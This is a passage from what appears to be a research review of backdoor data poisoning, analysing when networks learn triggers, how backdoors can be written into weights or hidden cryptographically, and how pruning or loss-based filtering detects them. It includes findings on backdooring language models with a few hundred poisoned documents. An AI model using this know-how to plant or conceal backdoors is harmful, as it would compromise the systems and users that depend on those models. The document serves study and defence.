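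The large gap on MNIST at α = 1 is hard to interpret because the two models' clean accuracies also differ by 12 percentage points. The theory predicts nearly equal clean accuracy in the two regimes, since a linear classifier is already the best possible for bell-shaped clusters with equal spread and a squared term can't improve on it. The two MNIST models must therefore differ in some way that the theory doesn't cover, and that difference may explain some of the gap in attack success. The lazy model's 33% on CIFAR-10 isn't evidence of a backdoor, since a model with 66% clean accuracy already gets about a third of its images wrong.

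A neural network trained with feature learning needed a weaker trigger than the same network trained without it, on all four data sets and at every poison fraction. This comparison is more relevant to real networks than the single neuron is, and it supports the same direction of effect, but it doesn't establish the exponent of −1/4 for networks in general.

### What the single neuron leaves out

The largest assumption is that the neuron already points at the trigger, whereas in real training the network has to learn that direction from the poisoned samples. Seddik and Seddik partly address this by training the direction u as well, with S = 1.5 and π = 0.1. The learned direction had 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16, and the success rate was within 0.03 of the highest any direction could achieve.

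The squared feature can become the easier route for the attacker even without perfect alignment. According to their approximate formula, the overlap only has to exceed about π^(1/4) of its maximum. This threshold falls as the poison gets rarer, from 32% at π = 0.01 to 10% at π = 0.0001, so less feature learning is needed to reach it.

But both results concern the average loss over an unlimited supply of data. With 10,000 samples, a poison fraction of 0.0001 amounts to half a poisoned sample, and a network would have to find the trigger's direction among hundreds or thousands of others with almost no examples. The formulas don't account for the difficulty of this search. Seddik and Seddik propose the law as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents that language models seem to need, but the formulas can't establish whether the law explains that number.

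The neuron counts against the flat-region account's claim that linear units are the root cause of backdoors. Its score curves everywhere along u, so it is not piecewise linear. Because of this curvature, the attack works with a weaker trigger than the exactly linear model needs. This result doesn't contradict the theorem about patches, because the trigger here is additive.

A curved detector can still score high on Zhang and colleagues' noise-based measure of linearity. Around a triggered input, noise z changes the squared feature by 2Az + z². When A is much larger than z, the 2Az term dominates, so the change is nearly linear in z.

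### Why stronger triggers don't backfire here

In Seddik and Seddik's model, the attack success rate levels off as the trigger gets stronger, whereas Flynn and colleagues found that it peaks and then declines. The two results are compatible because the peak appears when only the training strength increases and the test strength stays fixed, while Seddik and Seddik use the same strength in both.

The weights behave similarly in the two theories. In the quadratic neuron, β eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/A². The response to a matching test trigger, βA²/2, therefore approaches a constant, while the response to a fixed test trigger decreases.

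Feature learning doesn't protect an attacker who trains with a trigger much stronger than the one available later. For S = 1.5, T = 1 and π = 0.01, the exact formulas give a success rate of about 68% when the trigger has strength 5 in both training and testing. Training at strength 20 gives about 98% when the test trigger also has strength 20, but about 10% when it has strength 5, which is barely above the error rate of a clean classifier.

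When the strengths are matched and both π and the penalty are small, Seddik and Seddik's linear regime follows the same πα²/s² rule as Flynn and colleagues' model, though the two define π differently. Seddik and Seddik leave out the noise from a limited number of samples but add a feature that can adapt to the trigger.

### Learning the trigger by gradient descent

Unlike the two theories above, *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) follows training step by step. It analyzes a two-layer convolutional network whose filters start out small and random, so the network has to learn the trigger during training.

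Each image consists of patches. One patch contains one of K class features, whose sign depends on the label, and the others contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with a fixed trigger vector v. Each filter computes a response z to every patch, and the network applies an activation function to each response and adds up the results. The function equals z³/3 when z is between −1 and 1 and is linear outside that range.

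Let g be one filter's response to the trigger. The slope of z³/3 is z², so early in training, leaving out constants,

dg/dt ≈ π‖v‖²g²,

where π is now the share of the whole training set and ‖v‖ is the trigger's length. The response grows slowly at first and then very quickly. Since it starts in proportion to ‖v‖, the time the network needs to learn the trigger is proportional to 1/(π‖v‖³). A class feature of length 1 appears in 1/K of the images and takes a time proportional to K. Li and Liu describe this as a race, which the trigger wins if π‖v‖³ is well above 1/K.

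The race helps explain how a few poisoned images can influence a network trained on many clean ones. The clean images are spread across K class features, while every poisoned image contains the same trigger. If K = 100, each class feature appears in only 1% of the images. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a trigger twice as long as a class feature then needs to appear in more than 0.125% of the images to be learned first. The theorem guarantees a successful attack under a somewhat stricter condition, that π‖v‖² is well above 1/K, which here means the trigger must appear in well over 0.25% of the images.

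A network that learns the trigger first may still come to rely more on the class features once it has learned both. The attacker's false labels help prevent this. A poisoned image still contains its original class feature, but the false label makes that feature evidence for the wrong answer. If the class features grow too strong relative to the trigger, errors on poisoned images rise, and training corrects them. Li and Liu prove that, under their assumptions, the trigger keeps the larger influence on the network's answer.

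Li and Liu's condition implies a required trigger length proportional to π^(−1/2), the same exponent as in the lazy regime, even though their network learns features. This doesn't contradict Seddik and Seddik, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker triggers might also work. The two models make different, testable predictions about what happens when the trigger's sign is reversed. The quadratic neuron squares its feature, so a reversed trigger would activate the backdoor almost as well. Li and Liu's activation keeps the sign, so a reversed trigger would push the answer away from the target label.

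The theorem's conditions are far from practice. One requires the number of values in each patch to grow faster than the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 images, each patch would need billions of values, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that ordinary networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. When Li and Liu poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean images during the first five epochs.

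Li and Liu also varied the size of an MNIST training set and looked for the lowest poison fraction that gave more than 95% success. It was 4% for 4,000 images, 3% for 6,000, and 2% for both 8,000 and 10,000. They take this as support for their condition, but the condition depends on the fraction of poisoned images, so with K and the trigger fixed, a larger training set doesn't make it easier to meet. The number of poisoned images varied less than the fraction, ranging from 160 to 200. Because they left the other training settings unchanged, larger training sets probably also meant more weight updates, which would give the network more time to learn the trigger.

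### What frozen features predict about a real network

If feature learning matters this much, a lazy model should predict a real network's behaviour poorly. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) provides a test. A neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two images by comparing how the network's output for each would respond to small changes in the weights. If training stays in the lazy regime, an explicit formula gives the trained network's predictions from these similarities.

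Hayase and Oh used the formula to design poisoned images, then added them to the training data of a real network. The task was to classify CIFAR-10 images as trucks or deer, and the trigger was a faint pattern of vertical stripes. As a baseline, they used ordinary poisoned images, made by adding the trigger to random trucks.

| Poisoned images | Designed images: success predicted by the kernel | Designed images: success in the network | Ordinary images: success in the network |
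|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

The kernel badly overestimates the attack when there are few poisoned images. This seems to conflict with Seddik and Seddik's warning that lazy models underestimate how vulnerable networks are. But Hayase and Oh optimised the images against the kernel, so the images exploit the kernel's errors as well as what it predicts correctly. The overestimate may not apply to ordinary poisoned images.

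The choice of frozen features also strongly affects the attack's success. The kernel in the table uses the weights of a network already trained on clean data. When Hayase and Oh computed the kernel from random starting weights, ten images designed with this kernel gave a success rate of 11.3% on the real network. Images designed with an infinitely wide network's kernel gave 23.1%, about the same as ordinary poisoned images. Both attacks worked well on the kernels they were designed for, so these kernels were poor models of the real network. Features learned from clean data evidently affect how a network learns a backdoor, in addition to any trigger detector that the poison creates.

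For a single poisoned image with features φ_p and a triggered test image with features φ_a, the kernel formula shows what makes the poison strong. Write r_p and r_a for the parts of those features that no combination of clean training images can reproduce. Adding the poisoned image changes the score of the test image by

(r_p·r_a)/(r_p·r_p) × (the error on the poisoned image before it joined the training data).

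The poisoned image has the most influence when r_p points the same way as r_a but is much shorter. Because this leftover part is small, the model puts a large weight on it to fit the false label, and the full trigger at test time multiplies this weight. Consistent with this, the optimised images usually contained a weaker trigger than the attacker used at test time, and the fewer the images, the weaker the trigger. Flynn and colleagues' linear model behaves in the same way when a moderate training trigger works better than a strong one.

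However, frozen features don't automatically make a model easy to backdoor. Hayase and Oh ran the same optimisation on a Laplace kernel, for which similarity falls quickly with the distance between two images. Ten poisoned images gave a success rate of only 11%, even on the triggered images used to design them. With the neural tangent kernel, one poisoned image gave 100% on the same measure. Clean accuracy was 93% for both kernels. They attribute the difference to the neural tangent kernel allowing a training image to influence predictions for distant images, which is necessary for a trigger to work on many unrelated pictures.

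## Spare capacity and backdoors written directly into the weights

A network can carry a backdoor without losing clean accuracy only if some setting of its weights both solves the normal task and produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger appears. According to the spare-capacity account, ordinary networks have many such settings. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) formally defined this idea and worked out when a perfect backdoor can exist.

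### Memorisation capacity

In their setup, a learner chooses a classifier from a set H, such as all linear classifiers or all settings of one network's weights. Inputs come from a distribution D and have one of two labels. One classifier in H, called h*, labels every input correctly. A trigger is a change to an input that does not change its correct label.

The memorisation capacity is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k with the following property. However we assign a label b_i to each set, H contains a classifier ĥ such that

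- ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from D.

Both labels must be possible for each set, so the inputs in each set must have zero probability of appearing in clean data. The capacity therefore counts how many extra rules the learner can add about inputs that never occur in clean data, without making errors on those that do. It is at most the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way.

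To apply this to backdoors, take every clean input whose correct label isn't the target label and add the trigger to all of them. Each trigger available to the attacker gives one such set. Write C for the collection of these sets and mcap for the memorisation capacity when the X_i must come from C. Manoj and Blum's main result is then

mcap(h*, H, C) ≥ 1 if and only if a backdoor attack can succeed.

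Here, an attack succeeds only if some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned data without error, and a learner who minimises training errors ends up with a working backdoor, with high probability, no matter how many clean samples there are. If the capacity is at least k, the attacker can plant k different triggers at once.

### A problem with spare capacity and one without

The three-input example shows both cases. Suppose the learner can use only linear classifiers, the normal score is x1 − x2, and x3 is always zero in clean data. Adding 2·x3 to the score labels the whole plane x3 = 1 as A, and subtracting it labels the plane as B. Neither change affects the answers on clean data, so the capacity is at least 1. More generally, if clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. Manoj and Blum prove that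 a random direction, as in Peinemann and colleagues' attack, also works when d is large enough compared with s.

Now suppose that clean x3 varies between 0 and 0.2. The clean data then fill a solid block, and any tilt of the boundary between A and B misclassifies some of them. Only one linear decision boundary is correct, so the capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is also zero for linear classifiers through the origin whenever the data fill a convex region.

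But a practical backdoor can exist even when capacity is zero. If clean x3 is spread evenly between 0 and 0.002, the data still fill a solid, very thin block. Subtracting x3 from the score gives every input with x3 = 1 the label B and changes only about 0.1% of clean answers. This attack fails Manoj and Blum's test because enough clean data would reveal the errors, but a real attacker would accept them. The low-variance account fits this case better because it treats clean errors as a matter of degree.

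Capacity also depends on which classifiers the learner can choose from. If the learner can add the ReLU unit from the earlier example, the capacity is above zero even when x3 varies between 0 and 0.2. A bigger network that can compute everything a smaller one can has at least as much capacity.

### How many poisoned samples the theorem requires

A sufficient number of poisoned samples, up to a constant, is

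m = (VC(H) + log(1/δ))/ε,

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean samples doesn't appear, so the poison fraction can shrink towards zero as the training set grows. The formula rests on the usual argument for why learning works. A classifier that fits enough poisoned samples will, with high probability, also give the target label to most new triggered inputs.

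This explains how a trigger can generalise once training has fitted the poison, but the formula requires far more poisoned samples than real attacks need. A linear classifier through the origin with 784 inputs has a VC dimension of 784. Ignoring the constant, the formula gives about 16,000 poisoned samples for a 95% success rate, while Li and Liu's attacks on MNIST needed between 160 and 200. Deep networks have much larger VC dimensions. Manoj and Blum acknowledge, in a footnote on detection, that such arguments can't explain why deep networks generalise.

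The theorem also assumes that the learner's search through possible weights finds a classifier with the fewest training errors.

### Detecting the poisoned data

The same framework shows how a defender could notice the poison. Suppose the defender knows which triggers the attacker might use, and trains the classifier to match the label of every training image under all of them. The classifier must then answer "stop" for clean stop signs with a yellow square added, but "speed limit" for the poisoned ones, which are the same kind of picture. No classifier can do both, so with enough poisoned samples the training error stays high.

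A high error is therefore a reason to reject the data, and a low error means the classifier resists all the triggers on the list. When Manoj and Blum tried this on MNIST, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned data. They also prove that, if that share is small enough, filtering out the poison and learning a classifier that resists it are nearly equivalent problems, in that an algorithm for either one gives an algorithm for the other.

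The assumption that the defender knows the triggers is a strong one. For example, adversarial training against small changes to every pixel does not guarantee protection against a bright sticker. The training can also be computationally intractable, because each step has to find the most damaging trigger for each image.

### Setting the weights by hand

Adding a backdoor without training is the most direct way to show that a network has room for one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, using networks that had already learned their normal task. They chose units that had little effect on clean accuracy, changed those units' weights to make them respond strongly to a trigger, and strengthened their connection to the target label.

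Across four image datasets, the attack success rate was at least 96% in every backdoored network reported, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. The attack used 50 to 250 ordinary images to guide the weight changes and no poisoned training data.

The general argument is that single units can compute "and", "or" and "not", so an attacker can assemble any rule from them. A patch detector is a simple case, because it only has to check that several pixels all have the right values. It is harder to fit the rule into a network already trained for another task. Hong and colleagues found that altering any one of about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network reduced its accuracy by less than 5%. This is good evidence of spare capacity, but it doesn't show that an attacker could alter all those filters at once with so little loss.

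Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, needed even less spare capacity. Without using any data, they changed one unit in each layer before the output, plus the connections from the last of these units to the output. The attack success rate was 100% for all ten combinations of dataset and network. Clean accuracy fell by 0.83 percentage points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 2.68 percentage points for ResNet-101 on ImageNet, a much harder task.

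They also prove what the backdoor costs. If a clean input doesn't activate the altered units, the network gives exactly the same output as it would with those units deleted. The loss of clean accuracy is therefore the loss from removing one unit per layer. On ImageNet that loss is noticeable, so even a large network's units aren't all spare. (Cao and colleagues chose them at random, and a more careful choice might cost less.)

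Training on clean data can't remove this backdoor as long as no training image activates the altered units. When a ReLU unit is off, its weights receive no error signal, so training doesn't change them. The persistence is exact here, whereas Zhang and colleagues derived it only approximately, under the lazy-regime assumption.

Both constructions are proofs about expressivity, the range of functions a network can compute, and they cover only triggers that suit the network. Cao and colleagues optimised the trigger's pattern to match the first altered unit, and Hong and colleagues did something similar for CIFAR-10 and for a face-recognition network. A poisoner who picks a yellow square in advance has less freedom to match the trigger to the network, and relies on training to make the network respond to it.

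### Undetectable backdoors

If weights can hold any rule, they can also hold rules that are hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves results about how well an attacker who controls training can hide such a rule from observers who have a realistic amount of computing time but not the attacker's secret key.

| Backdoored model | Who can't detect the backdoor | Problem that must be hard |
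|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, with a signature check added | Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers | Inverting a one-way function, which is easy to compute forwards |
| Network with one layer of random cosine units | Someone with all the weights and training data | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) |
| Network with one layer of random ReLU units | Someone with all the weights and training data | Finding a planted clique, a fully connected group hidden in a random network |

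The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with a public key can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature of the rest and, if it is, changes its answer. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. But someone who reads the model's weights or code may well notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it.

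The second construction hides the backdoor from people who can inspect everything. The classifier is

h(x) = sign(Σ w_i·cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))),

where the g_i and b_i are supposed to be random and training fits only the output weights w_i. The attacker trains honestly on honest data but draws the "random" numbers from a specially designed distribution. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle. Every cosine changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving the lattice problem. The weakness is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key.

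Goldwasser and colleagues call the result for random features a proof of concept. Most networks don't keep their random starting weights, and the paper leaves open whether these backdoors would survive further training. It also doesn't show that ordinary data poisoning produces undetectable backdoors. The attacker in the paper tampers with the model or its random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

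### Why a possible backdoor need not be a learnable one

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes the gap between holding a backdoor and learning one precise. The argument applies to attacks in which information about the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned data:

1. The attacker trains on m samples, with labels that depend on whether each input satisfies the trigger rule, and gets a working backdoor.
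2. A defender with m labelled samples of the same kind runs the same training.
3. The defender gives the resulting network any input and checks whether the backdoor fires. This test is itself a classifier for the trigger rule. Its error rate is at most the larger of the network's rate of missed triggers and its rate of false alarms.

Any efficient training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labels has learned that rule, so poisoning can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, such as one that recognises codes computed with a well-hidden secret key. An attacker who sets the weights directly can install such a rule. In Kaneko's tests on language models, both the attacker and the defender performed at chance on a rule of this kind.

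The theorem requires training and test inputs to come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised, like those of Hayase and Oh. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get in practice.

Kaneko's result weakens spare capacity as an explanation. A network may have room for both a patch detector and a cryptographic check, but it can learn only the patch detector from labels. Something about patches must make them easy to learn, and spare capacity doesn't explain what that is. The theorem also doesn't explain why so few samples are enough, since it only compares the defender's needs with the attacker's.

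### Pruning backdoored networks

If learned backdoors occupy spare units, deleting those units should remove the backdoors. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removed the units that were least active on clean inputs and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by 4%. The attack success rate dropped from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. It fell sharply only after 68% to 82% of the units had been removed, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

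Some later results don't fit this pattern. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) covers spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. The poisoned samples kept their correct labels, and pruning at the same 4-point limit didn't reliably remove the backdoor. Attack success didn't change in three of the tests. The two largest drops were 25 and 28 percentage points, with standard errors of 14 and 27, so they may be due to chance.

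The paper's explanation is that poisoning doesn't edit the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with units that also do normal work. But ordinary poisoning with false labels doesn't edit the weights directly either, and the 2018 pruning results suggest that the resulting backdoors often depend on units that clean images rarely activate. The correct labels may matter more, because they let the network use the trigger together with real features of the target class.

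The weights that remain after pruning can also hold a backdoor. *Quarantine* (2022) describes sparse parts of backdoored networks that still carry the backdoor. A defender can recover a working trigger from these parts using only noise images. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes backdoors designed to stay inactive until somebody prunes the network. On two image datasets, the backdoor in MobileNetV2, a compact network, became reliable once half the weights were removed.

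### Training smaller networks

Pruning a trained network doesn't show whether a small one would have learned the backdoor. The clearest effect of model size appears in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which tests models that learn to match images with captions. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million and worked consistently with 30 million.

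Other studies from that period suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Abad and colleagues concluded that larger image classifiers are more vulnerable, but they compared different architectures. In *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), an attack that used a single image of the target class succeeded 46.6% of the time on a small digit network, 70.1% on a larger traffic-sign network and 92.4% on a face network. Because the tasks also differed, these figures can't isolate the effect of capacity.

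Shrinking a network can also reduce its accuracy on its main task. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) studies backdoors triggered by rare kinds of input rather than a stamped trigger, in models that many users train together. In one task, the attack succeeded easily when the model's layers had 100 or 200 dimensions. It was harder at 50 and 25, but accuracy on the main task was also lower at those sizes. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports a range of settings in which simpler models stay accurate and resist the backdoor, but this range shrinks with more poisoned training data or a more visible trigger.

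Recent results are mixed on whether larger models are easier to backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) reports that attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.77% with ResNet-18 to 70.76% with the deeper ResNet-34. The paper attributes the drop to connections that skip layers, but ResNet-18 has these too. The attacker adds the backdoor while converting a trained network's weights to lower precision, so the comparison doesn't test learning from poisoned data. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that average attack success against code-generating language models rose from 78.63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

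When poisoning works on a large model but fails on a small one, the reason is probably that training didn't find the weights for the backdoor, rather than that the small model lacked room for it. Cao and colleagues fitted a backdoor into one unit per layer, and even a model with a million parameters has far more units than that. Larger networks start with more random features, some of which may already respond slightly to the trigger, and this could make the backdoor easier to learn. Researchers could test this explanation by writing a backdoor by hand into the small model that resisted poisoning. If it worked without reducing clean accuracy, the model had enough capacity.

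## Poisoning experiments on how quickly and strongly triggers are learned

A network that has enough capacity for a backdoor can still fail to learn one, so capacity alone doesn't explain why training picks up triggers. Triggers may be easy to learn because they look much the same every time and the network can use them without recognizing anything else in the picture. If so, networks should learn poisoned images sooner than clean ones, and adding a few more poisoned images should change a network more than adding the same number of any other images.

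### Loss on poisoned images during training

Li, Koren and colleagues tested the first prediction in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks in turn, trained a small WideResNet on each version, and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

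| Attack | Trigger | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs | Success at 10% poison | Success at 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | yes | 100% | 99.5% |
| Trojan | watermark | yes | 100% | 97.1% |
| Blend | faint fixed pattern | yes | 100% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic | pattern that varies with the image | yes | 100% | 99.9% |
| CL | patch plus noise, labels kept correct | yes | 99.8% | 54.4% |
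| SIG | faint waves, labels kept correct | no | 99.5% | 62.1% |
| DFST | photo filter | yes | 99.8% | – |
| LBA | optimised pattern | no | 99.1% | – |
| FC | optimised noise | no | 88.5% | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that the loss on poisoned images falls faster for stronger attacks. Their results support this only loosely. The loss fell slowly for FC, which was weak, but it also fell slowly for SIG and LBA, which succeeded more than 99% of the time. For CL, it fell quickly at 10% poison, but CL had the lowest success rate of all the attacks at 1%. How fast a network learns a trigger at one poison fraction therefore poorly predicts how well the attack will work with less poison.

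The Dynamic attack uses a trigger whose pattern changes from image to image, yet the network learned it quickly, and the attack almost never failed even at a 1% poisoning rate. This suggests that a trigger doesn't have to look the same every time. The patterns presumably share something that the network can detect, even if it isn't a fixed set of pixels.

The comparison between poisoned and clean images is also a little unfair. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, as many as a whole class, and in the patch attack all the poisoned images contain the same few pixels. No natural feature of cats is that uniform. The label frequencies also favor the poisoned images. If the attacker stamps a random tenth of the images, 19% of the training set ends up with the target label and 9% with each of the others. A network that had learned only these frequencies would have a loss of 1.66 on poisoned images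 and 2.33 on clean ones. This difference can't explain a loss near zero, but it widens the early gap. A fairer control would paste some ordinary object into the same number of images, always with the same label.

The gap doesn't last, either. Li and colleagues took the 1% of training images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of a patch attack. Only 26% of these were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, where random picking would give about 10%, though the figure was 89% on traffic signs. By then the network had learned many clean images just as well. To keep poisoned and clean images apart, the researchers reversed the training step for any image whose loss fell below 0.5, and then every image in the lowest 1% was poisoned on all three datasets. Their defence uses this small set to unlearn the backdoor, and on CIFAR-10 it cut the average success rate of ten attacks from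 97.7% to 7.7%.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found the same overlap and a way to exploit the difference in speed. They deliberately train a heavily backdoored reference network, which is easier than training a clean one to recognise clean images, as earlier defences tried to do. In each round the network learns the images with the lowest loss and unlearns the rest, so its training data become increasingly poisoned. They then discard the images it fits best and train a new network on the remainder. The attack success rate stayed below 2% even in the worst case. The method depends on low-loss images being mostly poisoned, so its success is good evidence that the pattern holds across attacks, although they too mostly tested a poison fraction of 10%.

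### When the right answer depends on the original class

Every attack in Li and colleagues' comparison had a single target label. The head start should shrink when an attack has several. In Gu and colleagues' next-digit attack, which relabels each triggered digit as the next one, the trigger alone doesn't determine the label. A network that detects the trigger perfectly but can't yet tell digits apart can only guess among ten labels, which gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. It therefore can't fit the poisoned images before it learns to recognize digits.

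There is little direct evidence on this. Wang and colleagues' filter was worse at finding poisoned images when every class had its own target, which is consistent with the idea. *Backdoor Learning Curves* includes a similar attack on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, in which the attacker wants triggered images of each class to get the label of the next class. With 5% poison and ten epochs of fine-tuning, ResNet18 classified 96% of clean images correctly but gave the attacker's label to only 42% of triggered ones. With 15% poison, it gave the attacker's label to 88%. The normal task was clearly easier here. But the networks were pre-trained and had probably already seen these classes, and the trigger was a pattern spread over the whole image, so the shifted labels may not be the main reason for the difference.

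### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nothing in the data separates a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the labels, which were still correct. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. If a defence should remove the pictures of cats in hats, it's hard to say why it shouldn't also remove pictures of every other accessory that happens to go with one class. Similarly, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", even though nobody has tampered with its training data.

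Networks may learn rare patterns because some of them improve accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many of the features a classifier needs appear in only a few training images. A network that ignored anything found in only 1% of its data would resist many backdoors, but it would also classify less accurately. Khaddaj and colleagues also note that a defence guaranteed to withstand changes to any small set of training images can cover only a few such changes before accuracy falls.

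A defence therefore has to assume something about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they define strength by counting. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the average output, on images with the feature, of networks whose training sets contained exactly k other images with it. The output is the margin by which the network favours the image's training label. The strength is then

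s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example helps. One more picture of a rare dog breed makes a network noticeably better at that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little.

The argument for the assumption is that g has to start low, because otherwise the network would respond to the trigger without any poison, and end high, because otherwise the attack would fail. So g must rise steeply somewhere in between. This is true, but the method measures strength at only one value of k, and the steep rise might occur at a different one.

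For each of eight experiments, researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affects the output on every other image. In one experiment, a particularly effective trigger was on 5% of the images, so a random half contained about 1,250 poisoned ones. That was enough for the network to learn the trigger as well as it was going to, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was about zero. When the researchers used random subsets of 30%, with about 750 poisoned images each, the measured strength was clearly positive. A trigger can therefore look weak on this measure because it is so easy to learn.

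To check the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues ranked training images by the estimated effect of the poisoned images on each one, then measured how often a random poisoned image ranked above a random clean one. Random guessing would score 50%. The score was between 97.0% and 99.9% in seven experiments, and 60.9% in the saturated experiment before they changed the subset size.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because they don't compare the trigger with whiskers, wheels or any other natural feature. The calculation starts from the true list of poisoned images and finds that they mostly affect each other, as they would with any working backdoor. The paper's search algorithm is a better test because it isn't given that list and instead looks for groups of images that strongly support one another. It scored between 74.4% and 95.5%. If natural features had been much stronger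 than the trigger, the search would have kept returning those instead.

Removing the highest-ranked images and retraining also worked. In all eight experiments, accuracy on stamped images recovered to between 83% and 85%, after the strongest attack had reduced it to 11%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, perhaps partly because the search also flagged some rare but useful images as poison.

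### Learning curves for linear and kernel models

Li and colleagues measured speed in epochs. *Backdoor Learning Curves* uses a different measure, which also works for classifiers that have no epochs. Training minimises

(loss on clean data) + β·(loss on poisoned data) + λ·(penalty on large weights),

and β goes from 0, where the poison has no effect, to 1, where poisoned samples count fully. The learning curve shows the loss on triggered test images at each β. If it drops while β is still small, the classifier learns the backdoor even when training gives the poison little weight.

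The slope at β = 0 sums up the curve in one number. If w is the list of weights, the slope follows from the fact that the gradient of the whole expression has to stay at zero as β changes:

change in triggered loss per unit of β = −∇L_test · H⁻¹ · ∇L_poison.

The two gradients show which weight changes would reduce the loss on triggered test images and on poisoned training images. H measures how sharply the clean loss and the penalty curve upwards when the weights change. The backdoor is therefore easy to learn when both gradients point the same way, in a direction where the clean data hardly object. (The researchers then squeeze the result into a range from −1 to 1, with higher values for faster learning.)

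For a linear classifier with squared loss, the curvature along a trigger's direction is roughly s² + λ, where s² is the variance of clean inputs in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. Low variance makes the backdoor easy, as Flynn and colleagues found, and the penalty makes it harder, especially in low-variance directions. With λ = 0.01, the penalty halves the slope for a trigger along a direction with variance 0.01, but reduces it by only 1% where the variance is 1. If the normal task relies mainly on high-variance directions, a moderate penalty can therefore suppress the backdoor with almost no effect on clean accuracy.

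This would explain why simpler models can stay accurate and still resist the backdoor. The researchers found this with logistic regression, ridge classifiers and support vector machines (SVMs) trained on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Stronger penalties slowed backdoor learning. One sentence in the paper links this resistance to weak penalties for linear classifiers, but that contradicts the paper's own curves and is probably a slip. The penalty also helps explain why larger triggers are harder to resist. A model can spread the effect of a white patch on a black corner over all the patch's pixels, so a larger patch needs smaller weights to have the same total effect on the output. The penalty on squared weights for a 6 × 6 patch is therefore a quarter of the penalty for a 3 × 3 one.

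The results for these classifiers are also evidence on whether a backdoor needs piecewise-linear units. Only the MNIST results are relevant, because those classifiers worked directly on pixels, while the ones for the other two datasets worked on features from AlexNet, which uses ReLUs. On MNIST, the linear classifiers learned the backdoor only when each original class had its own trigger, for the same reason that they can't carry out the next-digit attack.

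The SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel is the more interesting case. It scores an image by its similarity to training images, where

similarity = exp(−γ·(squared distance)).

This function is smooth and has no linear part. When the penalty was weak, the SVM learned the backdoor without losing clean accuracy. When the researchers reduced γ, which makes the SVM behave more like a linear classifier, it learned the backdoor more slowly. If linearity were the root cause, one would expect it to learn the backdoor faster.

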